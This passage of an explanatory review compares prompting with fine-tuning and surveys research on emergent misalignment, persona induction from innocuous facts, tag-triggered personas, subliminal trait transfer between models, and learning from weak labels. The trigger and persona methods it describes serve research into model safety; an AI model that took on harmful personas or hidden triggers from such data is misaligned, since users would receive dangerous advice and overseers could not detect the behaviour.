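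The bias towards comparing numbers also appeared in Qwen3-8B and in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. It was weaker when the researchers replaced the numbers with adjectives running from "abysmal" to "amazing", so models may show less of this bias when the labelled examples are ordinary text.

Confavreux and colleagues then looked at the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For every query they recorded the activations u at its last token, and they compared queries by cosine similarity:

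cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. After SFT, the activations in the middle layers collapsed into two opposite clusters, one for each label. In the prompted model, they remained varied and still reflected the particular numbers. Training only a LoRA adapter reduced the collapse but did not make the activations resemble those of the prompted model.

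The measure shows that the label dominates the direction of the activations just before the fine-tuned model answers, but the model may still hold other information about the input. Two activations with a cosine similarity near 1 can still differ in a small component that later layers use, and other tokens may hold information that the last one lacks. The researchers also didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, so the evidence that the collapse affects generalization is only correlational. They predict that SFT will make it harder for a model to transfer what it learned to similar tasks. If so, a model trained on "allowed" and "not allowed" might handle a later exception badly if the exception depends on a detail the labels didn't reflect, but nobody has tested this with the two-number task.

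### Valid and invalid strings

Ghosh and colleagues taught models the grammars of six artificial languages, which are more complex than a line across a grid. In one of them, a rule expands a symbol into either "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability, and higher rules arrange these pieces into longer strings. Eighteen open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, received between 1 and 1,024 valid strings, as far as their context limits allowed.

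The strictest test compared new valid strings with strings one edit away from valid. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a model gives a random valid string a higher probability than a random invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5. Fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99 given enough strings, such as 512. In-context learning scores varied much more between models. With at most 32 strings, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen 2.5 and Mistral.

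Those two results come from different amounts of data. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning still did better in most models, and its lead grew as the number of strings increased. However, in-context learning came close to fine-tuning in the versions of Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters. In-context performance dropped more than fine-tuned performance when the researchers wrote the same grammar in tokens that are rare in pretraining data. In-context learning may therefore work less well for a shop that marks its replies with invented codes than for one that uses ordinary words.

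The researchers also tested models that had learned one language on five others, each with more of the grammar changed than the last. In-context learning and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language with the least changed grammar. This is weak evidence about oversight, because a string that obeys the changed grammar may break the original one. The test measures how much learning one rule helps with a different rule, whereas the shop wants the same rule to hold for new kinds of request.

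Ghosh and colleagues compared the inductive biases of in-context learning and fine-tuning by checking whether the same valid strings were easy or hard under both. The correlation in difficulty was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the models received more examples. The biases were most alike when the models had only partly learned the language under both methods. These results are for models without instruction tuning. The fine-tuning updated every weight, so adapters might behave differently.

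### Is in-context learning a form of gradient descent?

Researchers disagree about how in-context learning works, and the main accounts lead to different expectations about the gap between the channels. One account holds that the model carries out gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning, as it reads the examples. Take a simple model that predicts y as Wx, and N examples. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, changes W by

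ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

and so changes the prediction for a new input x by

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)(xᵢᵀx)

Each example contributes its error, yᵢ − Wxᵢ, multiplied by xᵢᵀx, which measures how well the example matches the new input. Attention layers compute weighted sums of this kind. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives weights that make a single simplified attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent, and reports that transformers trained on suitable problems reach the same solution.

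If a language model did the same with its own weights, in-context learning and fine-tuning should generalize alike once the training settings matched. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that the evidence does not extend to language models. The transformers in the supporting experiments were trained only on sequences of examples from one family of tasks, while language models train on ordinary text. The hand-built solution also needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA-7B's matrices have far fewer. Gradient descent over a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, while in-context learning is sensitive to their order.

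Training that processes one example at a time also depends on order, which weakens the last objection. Shen and colleagues therefore also compared in-context learning with order-sensitive training methods, and found in-context learning considerably more sensitive to order. They then gave LLaMA-7B up to eight labelled examples, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning. Switching from prompting to fine-tuning changed the model's most probable tokens more than reordering the examples in the prompt did. Overfitting may explain some of this difference, since the fine-tuned models made 200 passes over very few examples.

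Dherin and colleagues showed that a change of weights can reproduce the effect of any context, and their result doesn't rely on gradient descent. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result towards more realistic transformers and confirms it on linear regression. But the equivalent change differs from one request to the next. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) wrote one fixed update based on this result into a small model. The model answered 13% of test items correctly, compared with 89% when it had the examples in the prompt. They tuned only the layer and the size of the update, so a better implementation might score higher.

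### Is it Bayesian inference?

The other main account treats the prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. The model then averages over the rules it considers possible:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_h p(y | x, h) p(h | D)

On this account, the prior p(h) comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning can change it but a prompt can't. Prompting and fine-tuning should therefore differ most when the examples are consistent with several rules, and the prompted model should lean towards rules that are common in ordinary text. The tendency to judge which number is larger fits this prediction well.

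Xie and colleagues showed mathematically in 2022 that an ideal predictor trained on a certain mixture of random processes would learn in context by implicit Bayesian inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that this result depends on specific assumptions and doesn't cover arbitrary prompts. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) extends the idea with a model in which pretraining weights whole strategies by their accuracy and complexity, and the answer to a prompt is a weighted average of those strategies' predictions.

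The prior can be partly measured. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3 models up to 49 points from an unknown curve and asked for the next value. The predictions fitted an expectation of rough curves better than one of smooth curves, though the difference is exaggerated because rough curves allow more variation. After the researchers trained adapters on smooth curves, the models' in-context predictions became more consistent with smoothness. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model interprets examples later given in a prompt.

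Real language models don't follow Bayes's theorem exactly. A Bayesian learner should ignore the order of the examples if the order carries no information. Its average prediction should also stay the same when it generates more examples and adds them to its own prompt, because these contain no new evidence. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found that models including Llama 2 and GPT-4 failed such tests in some settings, with predictions drifting as generated examples accumulated. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that newer models also generally violate Bayes's theorem when they update beliefs in context, but come much closer to following it when they can reason and run code.

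Falck and colleagues' results rule out a learner that treats the examples as unordered and does exact Bayesian updating. They count less against a looser Bayesian account, because order usually matters in text. A learner that gave some weight to the rule "the labels alternate" would make the same mistake as the prompted Llama 3. But the looser account is harder to refute, because a suitable prior can explain almost any bias after the fact.

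### How much each channel can hold

Chlon and Huang derive limits that apply however in-context learning works. They measure a channel's gain in bits. If teaching raises the probability of the correct answer from 1/8 to 1/2, the gain is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/8) = 2 bits. Averaged over queries, the gain is

gain = I(Q; Z) + KL₀ − decoding loss

Here Z is what the channel keeps from the data, either the model's stored intermediate results for the prompt or its new weights. I(Q; Z) is the number of bits that Z contains about the answer Q. KL₀ is the most a model can gain by correcting its general expectations, for example by learning that every answer is either "allowed" or "not allowed". The decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one it could make from Z.

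A prompted model can gain at most KL₀ plus the information in the examples that fit in its context window. Fine-tuning can use any number of examples, but P trained weights of b bits each store at most bP bits. That limit hardly matters for a short rule, since an adapter with a million 16-bit weights can store up to 16 million bits. If all the examples fit in the window, the prompted model has all the information that fine-tuning could learn from them. Fine-tuning can then outperform prompting by at most the prompted model's decoding loss.

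The formula also applies to the sixteen marked replies. These examples would look the same under h₁ and h₂, so they contain no information about which answer the developer wants on new replies where the two rules disagree. I(Q; Z) is therefore zero for both channels, and neither can do better than a good general expectation.

Chlon and Huang compared prompting with fine-tuning on a transformer with 104,194 weights that had learned to solve regression problems in context. When the model's context window held only the last 16 examples, fine-tuning did better than prompting once there were 256 examples to train on. When every example fit in the window, prompting did better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse. GPT-2 showed the opposite result, with fine-tuning on four passages of text saving 0.35 to 0.55 bits more per token than prompting,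 even though all four passages fit in its window. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 was failing to make a general adjustment to the text that its prompt would have allowed.

The formula assumes that each channel builds its memory from the data and from randomness unrelated to the queries. The ceilings further assume that examples and queries come independently from the same task. Using the ceilings to prove which channel will have the higher gain requires knowing the information terms exactly, which is realistic only for artificial tasks. All the results are averages, so a channel could have the higher average gain and still fail on the rare request from someone trying to find a customer's home.

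### When the channels agree and when they part

Prompting and fine-tuning agree most closely on simple, familiar tasks. Skianis and Likas gave Qwen2.5-0.5B sixteen examples each of six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and past tenses. It scored 89.3% on average with the examples in its prompt and between 86.5% and 88.2% after four kinds of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models gave the same output as the prompted one on 81% to 83% of the items, mostly because both were right. When the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned ones repeated its mistake only 13% to 18% of the time.

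The training examples all used the form "Input" and "Output". When the researchers switched to a question and an answer, the prompted model still scored 89%, but a model with only one weight matrix fine-tuned fell to 48%. Because every training example used the original wording, the examples fitted "do this task" and "do this task when you see this form" equally well. This result comes from one small model and one narrow kind of fine-tuning, but a developer whose five hundred refusals all follow the same template could have a similar problem.

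Prompting and fine-tuning therefore tend to generalize similarly when the rule is already familiar from pretraining, the examples identify it, and the new cases resemble them. When the examples fit more than one rule, the prompted model relies more on preferences from pretraining than the fine-tuned model does, and these may or may not match what the developer wants. Fine-tuning works better when the rule is unfamiliar and takes hundreds of examples to learn.

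None of these experiments taught a model a prohibition and then had someone try to get around it. For the shop, though, choosing better examples looks more dependable than choosing between prompting and fine-tuning, because a reply that gives the shop's own address, marked "allowed", is evidence for h₁ in either the prompt or the training data.

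## When narrow examples change a model's general behaviour

The shop's marked replies fitted two rules, both about addresses, but examples can also change what a model does on subjects they don't cover. Suppose that in some old replies, the shop told customers to keep using a recalled heater. A developer who trained an assistant on those replies would expect bad advice about heaters, but the assistant might also start giving dangerous advice about medicines or talking about wanting power over people.

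### Bad code, bad advice and harmless facts

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave harmfully in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning assistants on answers that contained insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), their models then gave toxic answers to general questions, with the largest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational, so the security holes alone can't explain it.

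Researchers usually test a fine-tuned model by asking it open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and the researchers count the coherent answers with low alignment scores. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. The rate was generally highest on questions about safety and harm, which most resemble the training data.

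Results also depend on the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that among Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in the versions specialized for programming. Bad advice causes it in more models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls emergent misalignment robust across model families, sizes and training methods, even with an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. An adapter's rank limits how complex its change to each weight matrix can be.

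The cause is still in dispute. One explanation is that models learn to represent malicious characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens those representations. Another is that further training itself erodes a model's earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, which provides some support for erosion. The most downvoted answers caused more, so erosion is probably not the only cause.

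Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalization by similarity. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each test prompt were from the average for the training prompts. The greater this distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Switching the format of the training examples between advice and code, while keeping their content, lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. On this account, training on the heater replies would make answers about other products more harmful than answers about, say, translation.

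Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that bad behaviour outside the training domain rises with bad behaviour inside it, along roughly the same curve for Qwen and Llama models. A lower learning rate or a shorter run reduced the spread mostly because the models learned the narrow behaviour less strongly. Fine-tuning only the later layers worked better, because the models still learned the narrow behaviour but it spread less. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that some common remedies only hide the bad behaviour until a particular context brings it back.

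The training examples don't have to be harmful. In weird generalization, a model trained on narrow data takes on a broad character that the data suggest. For example, models fine-tuned on the bird names of an earlier period sometimes answer as if they lived in that period. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a 2026 post by Benji Berczi and colleagues, describes training GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Adolf Hitler in question-and-answer form. Each fact, such as his birth in Austria near the German border, was innocuous and not meant to identify him on its own. When asked about details such as its name and birthplace, the model answered as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data, and 99% after five.

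### Biographical facts in a prompt

Berczi and colleagues then tested whether the same kind of facts would have this effect in a prompt, without any training. They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 of these facts and asked it five questions about its identity. They also asked five unrelated questions, on topics such as gender roles and guests for a historical dinner party. Another model scored the answers to these for alignment from 0 to 100. They asked each question 20 times, in separate conversations.

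Llama answered as Hitler half the time with about six facts in its prompt, and nearly always with 15. Its average alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53, although none of the facts was about ethics or politics. Reported scores were as low as 20 to 30 with 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell less, from about 91 to 74, because many of those questions have little to do with the persona.

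The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which allows a rough comparison between prompting and fine-tuning. With the facts in its prompt, the model answered as Hitler at most about 90% of the time, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Both methods can therefore produce the persona in the same model, but they used different amounts of data, and their effects on alignment can't be compared because the post gives no alignment score for the fine-tuned version.

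A prompt can also tie the persona to a trigger. The researchers put each Hitler fact between a start tag and an end tag, and mixed these with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary assistant, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace". Llama answered tagged questions as Hitler almost every time, but stayed closer to its normal behaviour on untagged ones. When they moved the tags to the ordinary answers, the pattern reversed. A developer could create such a trigger by accident, for instance if all the careless replies in a prompt came from one branch of the shop and began with that branch's name.

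The effect extended to some other characters and models. Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B also took on the Hitler persona, though less readily than Llama. When given facts about a US president, Llama gave answers that fit that president 40% to 60% of the time. A single example from the *Terminator* films made GPT-4.1 give villainous answers about 44% of the time when the prompt set the scene in 1984, the year in which the character is a killer.

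But three datasets from the original research on weird generalization, covering German cities, Israeli dishes and the bird names, produced essentially no change of persona in context, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only call up a character that is already well represented in the pretraining data. A list of dishes doesn't suggest anyone in particular, unlike the facts about Hitler, which all describe one famous man.

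### How evidence for a persona adds up

The sudden change at about six facts fits a model that Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed for prompts. They treat each example as evidence for a persona c against the alternative c′, which is every other way the model might behave. After N examples that all fit the persona, the log-odds are

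log [p(c | N) / p(c′ | N)] = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The probability of the persona is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the log-odds.

Suppose the persona starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so b is about −6.9, and take γ = 2.8 and α = 0.5. These values are illustrative, chosen to put the change near six facts.

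| Facts in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 2 | −6.9 + 2.8 × √2 ≈ −2.9 | 5% |
| 6 | −6.9 + 2.8 × √6 ≈ 0 | 49% |
| 15 | −6.9 + 2.8 × √15 ≈ 3.9 | 98% |

The first two facts add more to the persona's log-odds than the next four, but they barely change the model's behaviour because the persona starts out so improbable. A developer who saw no harm from a prompt with two bad examples could therefore still get harmful behaviour from one with six.

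Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including a psychopathic one, and up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers. On held-out data, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the language model's actual probabilities was 0.98. Steering the language model by adding a vector to its activations shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, like a change in b. However, they fitted the formula to averages over many prompts and didn't study fine-tuning.

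Berczi and colleagues extend the idea, proposing that fine-tuning also changes b. To test this, they took the GPT-4.1 models trained on the Hitler facts and filled the prompt with counter-evidence in the form of answers from an ordinary AI assistant, such as one explaining that it has no physical form and so doesn't wear glasses. These answers recovered about 68% of the alignment the model had lost after two passes of training, but only 14% after five.

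The formula predicts this direction. A model that answers as Hitler 71% of the time has log-odds of about 0.9, while one that does so 99% of the time has log-odds of about 4.6, so the second needs about five times as much counter-evidence. This is only a rough check, since the recovery figures measure how aligned the model's answers are, not how often it answers as Hitler.

Other results fit the log-odds account less well. With four or eight counter-examples, the models trained for one or two passes became more likely to answer as Hitler. The researchers think the question-and-answer format initially triggered the persona because it resembled the training data. In another model, trained to adopt the persona only when a tag was present, tagged counter-evidence cut the rate of answers in persona from 60% to 0%, but untagged counter-evidence raised it to 72%. A single b can't describe a model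 that treats tagged and untagged text differently. The bird names are also a problem, because if training and prompting add to the same log-odds, data that change the persona through training should also change it in a prompt, unless 90 examples read once are too few.

### Is the prompted model only playing a part?

A reader who tried to replicate the experiment objected in the comments that the prompted model may be role-playing. When the reader gave 15 facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one answer said that the user seemed to be putting together a person's profile, and another discussed the views of "the individual in question". If so, the model is inferring what the user seems to want, which is closer to following an unstated instruction than to a change of character.

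Berczi and colleagues largely accepted this. They had seen similar answers, and replied that taking on a persona in context is "largely role-play". But they argued that the model still adopts the character's typical behaviour, as it does after fine-tuning, and that the only difference may be whether it is aware of playing a part. Their early experiments suggest that fine-tuned models adopt the persona more fully.

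For oversight, whether the model was playing a role matters less than how easily a developer can stop the behaviour. Dangerous advice puts the user at the same risk either way. But if the model is following what it takes to be the user's wishes, a clear instruction from the developer should be able to override them, and experiments with bad advice provide evidence for this.

### Bad advice as an example or as a document

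Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. In one condition, the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to users, followed by a space for the next answer. In the other, the same text appeared as documents to consult. They then asked 64 questions, most of them about other things. When the advice appeared as an assistant's answers rather than as documents, the model gave misaligned answers 30.0 percentage points more often with the financial advice and 31.6 points more often with the sports advice. The rate with documents stayed below 1%.

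One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. When the advice was presented as examples, the model recommended cutting off the user's existing social support to force them to adapt, but it suggested learning the language gradually and finding a community when the same advice was presented as documents.

When the researchers told the model to continue in the style of documents containing unsafe advice, misalignment on unrelated questions rose to 54.3%, from about 0% without this instruction. The same instruction had no such effect when the documents contained safe advice. Adding a system message that marked the documents as untrusted evidence reduced misalignment from between 40% and 56% to zero in each of four tests, with 105 answers per test. This fits the role-play reading, though the attacks in these tests explicitly asked for imitation, and the researchers didn't try attacks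 optimized to defeat the system message.

The shop would be much safer putting the old heater replies in the prompt as records to consult than as sample dialogues. But many models showed no difference between the two conditions. Grok 4.1 was susceptible, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 were not, and most of the smaller open models refused to follow the examples or became incoherent. Even in Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. The formula for personas doesn't predict that decline, because it assumes that more examples always add evidence.

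Emergent misalignment is therefore not unique to fine-tuning, but the prompted version may be a different phenomenon with similar effects. Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models given eight malicious answers in the prompt. After fine-tuning, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data (average correlation −0.75). With the malicious answers in the prompt, the average correlation was +0.43, so prompts far from the insecure code were, if anything, more affected. They take this as evidence against the view that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona.

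However, this comparison used different examples for each method. The prompted models saw the eight malicious answers but never the insecure code, so there was little reason for their behaviour to depend on how closely a question resembled that code. A fairer test would use the same examples for both methods, either by putting the code in the prompt or by fine-tuning the models on the eight answers.

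### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Unlike in the experiments so far, what the examples teach would be hard to guess from reading them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a model a system prompt such as "You love cats" and ask it for lists of numbers. They discard any output that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the system prompt. Finally, they ask this copy, called the student, questions such as what its favourite animal is.

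The student often names the first model's favourite more than it did before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding in Qwen2.5-7B, though the size of the effect differed somewhat. The effect isn't limited to numbers or preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on ordinary answers from a model that was good at it, though the student's accuracy remained far below that model's 97.6%. So if the shop had another model write its five hundred refusals, someone who read them all might still miss some of what a model would learn from them.

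Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarize a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that offers a partial explanation. It concerns a teacher and a student that start from the same weights, and shows that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the geometry. Write the teacher's weights as θ₀ + εd, where θ₀ is the student's starting point, d is a direction of length 1 and ε is the distance between them. A training step δ changes the squared distance between the two models by

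‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ·d)

If the step points even slightly in the direction d, δ·d is positive, and for a short enough step the second term outweighs the first. The student then gets closer to the teacher, whatever the data are about.

A student whose weights are closer to the teacher's won't necessarily show the trait. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the experiment with cats, because that teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its system prompt. But the theorem helps explain why researchers have reported no transfer between models with different starting weights.

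*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on training with adapters. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was weak at very low and very high adapter ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. They also found that the student usually needs to see the same system prompt in training and testing. The table shows how often the student named wolves as its favourite animal after training with a rank-32 adapter. Without training, the rate was 8.9%.

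| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

For each test prompt, the rate was highest when training had used the same prompt. The prompts for Qwen and ChatGPT differ only in the names of the assistant and the company. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect for cats and eagles remained. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likens subliminal learning to learning a new system prompt, and reports that adding the same extra tokens to the system prompt in training and testing makes the effect much stronger. The user's message matters too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*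 (2026), transfer between copies of a small model, Pythia-160M, roughly halved when the student's training prompts left out the example numbers that the teacher had seen.

The claim about adapters is less secure. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that Cloud and colleagues found the effect most consistently in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and that OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. Those results may or may not have depended on adapters. The learning rate could also affect the comparison. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tunes it separately for every adapter rank and for full fine-tuning, because the best learning rate depends on the rank. An experiment that uses one learning rate throughout could make some settings look worse than they are. Nief and colleagues show that the adapter's rank matters in the models they tested, but not that the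 effect always needs an adapter.

Of these effects, subliminal learning is the most likely to be specific to fine-tuning, but prompts can produce something related. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a test of whether telling a small Llama model that it loves a certain number, such as 087, makes it more likely to name a certain animal, such as owls, as its favourite. In the version trained to follow instructions, it did for owls, eagles and wolves, but not for cats or dogs. This is a much weaker test than showing a model thousands of number lists, because the researchers pick the numbers for their connection with the animal. The two effects may also have different causes, since Qwen picks up a preference for cats from number lists quite readily, while Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

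## Learning from weak, wrong or incomplete supervision

The shop's sixteen marked replies were consistent with two rules, but every mark was correct. If the developer had ten thousand replies to mark, they would probably give the job to a clerk or a small, cheap model, and some marks would be wrong or missing. How well the assistant learns the address rule would depend on the kind of mistakes the clerk or model makes, and perhaps on whether the marks are put in a prompt or used for fine-tuning.

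### Four faults in a set of labels

| Fault | In the shop | What it means to preserve the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | The clerk clicks the wrong button on one reply in twenty | The assistant answers as it would have after correct marks |
| Systematic errors | The clerk marks every very long reply "not allowed" | The assistant protects addresses and ignores length |
| Labels only for easy cases | The clerk marks replies that state an address and skips those that hint at one | The assistant applies the same rule to hints |
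| Labels from a weaker judge | A small model marks the replies and misses most hints | The assistant catches hints that the small model missed |

Random errors are the easiest to overcome because they partly cancel out. If one label in five is wrong and a learner goes by the majority label across five similar replies, it will be misled about 6% of the time. With fifteen similar replies, this falls to 0.4%. More data does not correct a systematic error, because the labeler keeps repeating it. Something else must then lead the model to the intended rule, such as the inductive biases that also matter when labels are correct.

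Labels that cover only easy cases may all be correct, but they don't determine how the rule applies to hard ones. A weaker judge tends to make occasional mistakes, have its own biases and do worst on hard cases.

### Measuring whether a model surpasses its supervisor

A model trained on a weaker judge's labels sometimes does better than the judge, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to measure it. They fine-tune a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. A larger model, the student, trains on these labels. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, and its score is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

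PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose a small model marks 70% of the shop's replies correctly. A large model scores 84% after training on the small model's marks and 90% after training on correct ones. The PGR is (84 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.7, so the large model has recovered 70% of the gap. If it had copied all the small model's marks, including the mistakes, its PGR would be 0.

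But the large model might have scored 86% if the developer had simply asked it which replies give away an address. Training on the weak marks would then have made it worse. For this reason, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that the student should also have to beat the same model without any weak supervision. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, use this baseline in a similar measure for models that learn from easy cases:

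supervision gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

Putting the shop's figures into this formula, with the student's 84% in place of the score after easy training, gives (84 − 86) / (90 − 86) = −0.5. The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether a result counts as a success or a failure. This is a real concern because some of the students that Burns and colleagues trained on chess puzzles did worse than the same models with no training on puzzles.

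### Random errors in a prompt and in training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) come closest to a matched comparison on wrong labels in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*. They gave GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL and GPT-J the same 16 labelled examples, either in a prompt or through SFT, and varied the share of wrong labels from none to all. The six tasks included judging film reviews and sorting news stories by topic. The table gives the smallest and largest models' average macro-F1 scores out of 100, which weight rare and common categories equally.

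| Wrong labels | GPT2-Large, fine-tuned | GPT2-Large, prompted | GPT-J, fine-tuned | GPT-J, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.1 | 37.9 | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| 25% | 39.5 | 36.4 | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| 50% | 35.9 | 32.0 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 75% | 32.2 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 30.9 |
| 100% | 28.9 | 29.4 | 25.4 | 29.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is less sensitive to wrong labels than fine-tuning. In GPT2-Large, each additional 10% of wrong labels lowered the score by about 1.7 points with fine-tuning and 0.9 points with prompting. But the prompted model started nine points lower, so its score had less room to fall, and it stayed below the fine-tuned model until every label was wrong. A model that ignored its examples would seem perfectly robust on this measure. In GPT-J, which made better use of the prompt, the drops were 2.0 and 1.9 points. GPT-J's scores with the two methods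 are almost the same up to 75% wrong labels, and the differences are small compared with the variation between tasks and runs.

The last row also tests systematic rather than random error. When a task has only two labels and every example has the wrong one, the examples consistently teach the opposite rule. A high score then shows that the model failed to learn from its examples, which is good only if the developer didn't intend to teach that rule.

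The advantage of prompting was clearer when the labels were correct but unbalanced. In the most skewed two-label sets, only about one example in sixteen had the rarer label. As the labels became less balanced, GPT-J's average score across all tasks fell from 49.9 to 35.3 with fine-tuning, but only from 50.6 to 45.9 with prompting. Forbidden replies are usually rare, so a company with only a few examples of them may do better to put them in a prompt than to fine-tune on a small, unbalanced set. However, GPT-J is a very old model, and the test used only 16 examples.

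Later work confirms that wrong labels in a prompt reduce accuracy. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, built prompts of ten examples from collections in which up to half the labels were wrong. In one set-up, Mistral-7B's accuracy at recognizing hateful tweets fell from 74.6% to 57.5%. They then trained a small model on a correctly labeled tenth of the data and used it to correct labels before putting them in the prompt. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, GPT-Neo's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 51.5% when half the labels were wrong, but only to 76.2% with this correction. A developer who can check some of the labels could use the same method.

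A prompted model's tolerance for random error also depends on its earlier training and on the kind of error. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained small transformers to fit linear functions to examples in a prompt. The models handled moderate errors of several common kinds, but did much worse when errors were proportional to the answer or included occasional extreme values. Training on prompts that contained errors made the models more robust to large errors later. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), small models memorized the wrong labels in their prompts, yet could classify new inputs correctly when 40% of the labels were wrong. A model that repeats the clerk's mistakes on the marked replies may therefore still have learned the rule, so a developer should test it on new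 replies with correct marks.

### Labels from a weaker judge

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller ones. On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap between the smaller model's accuracy and the accuracy they reached when trained on correct labels. On the task closest to oversight, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

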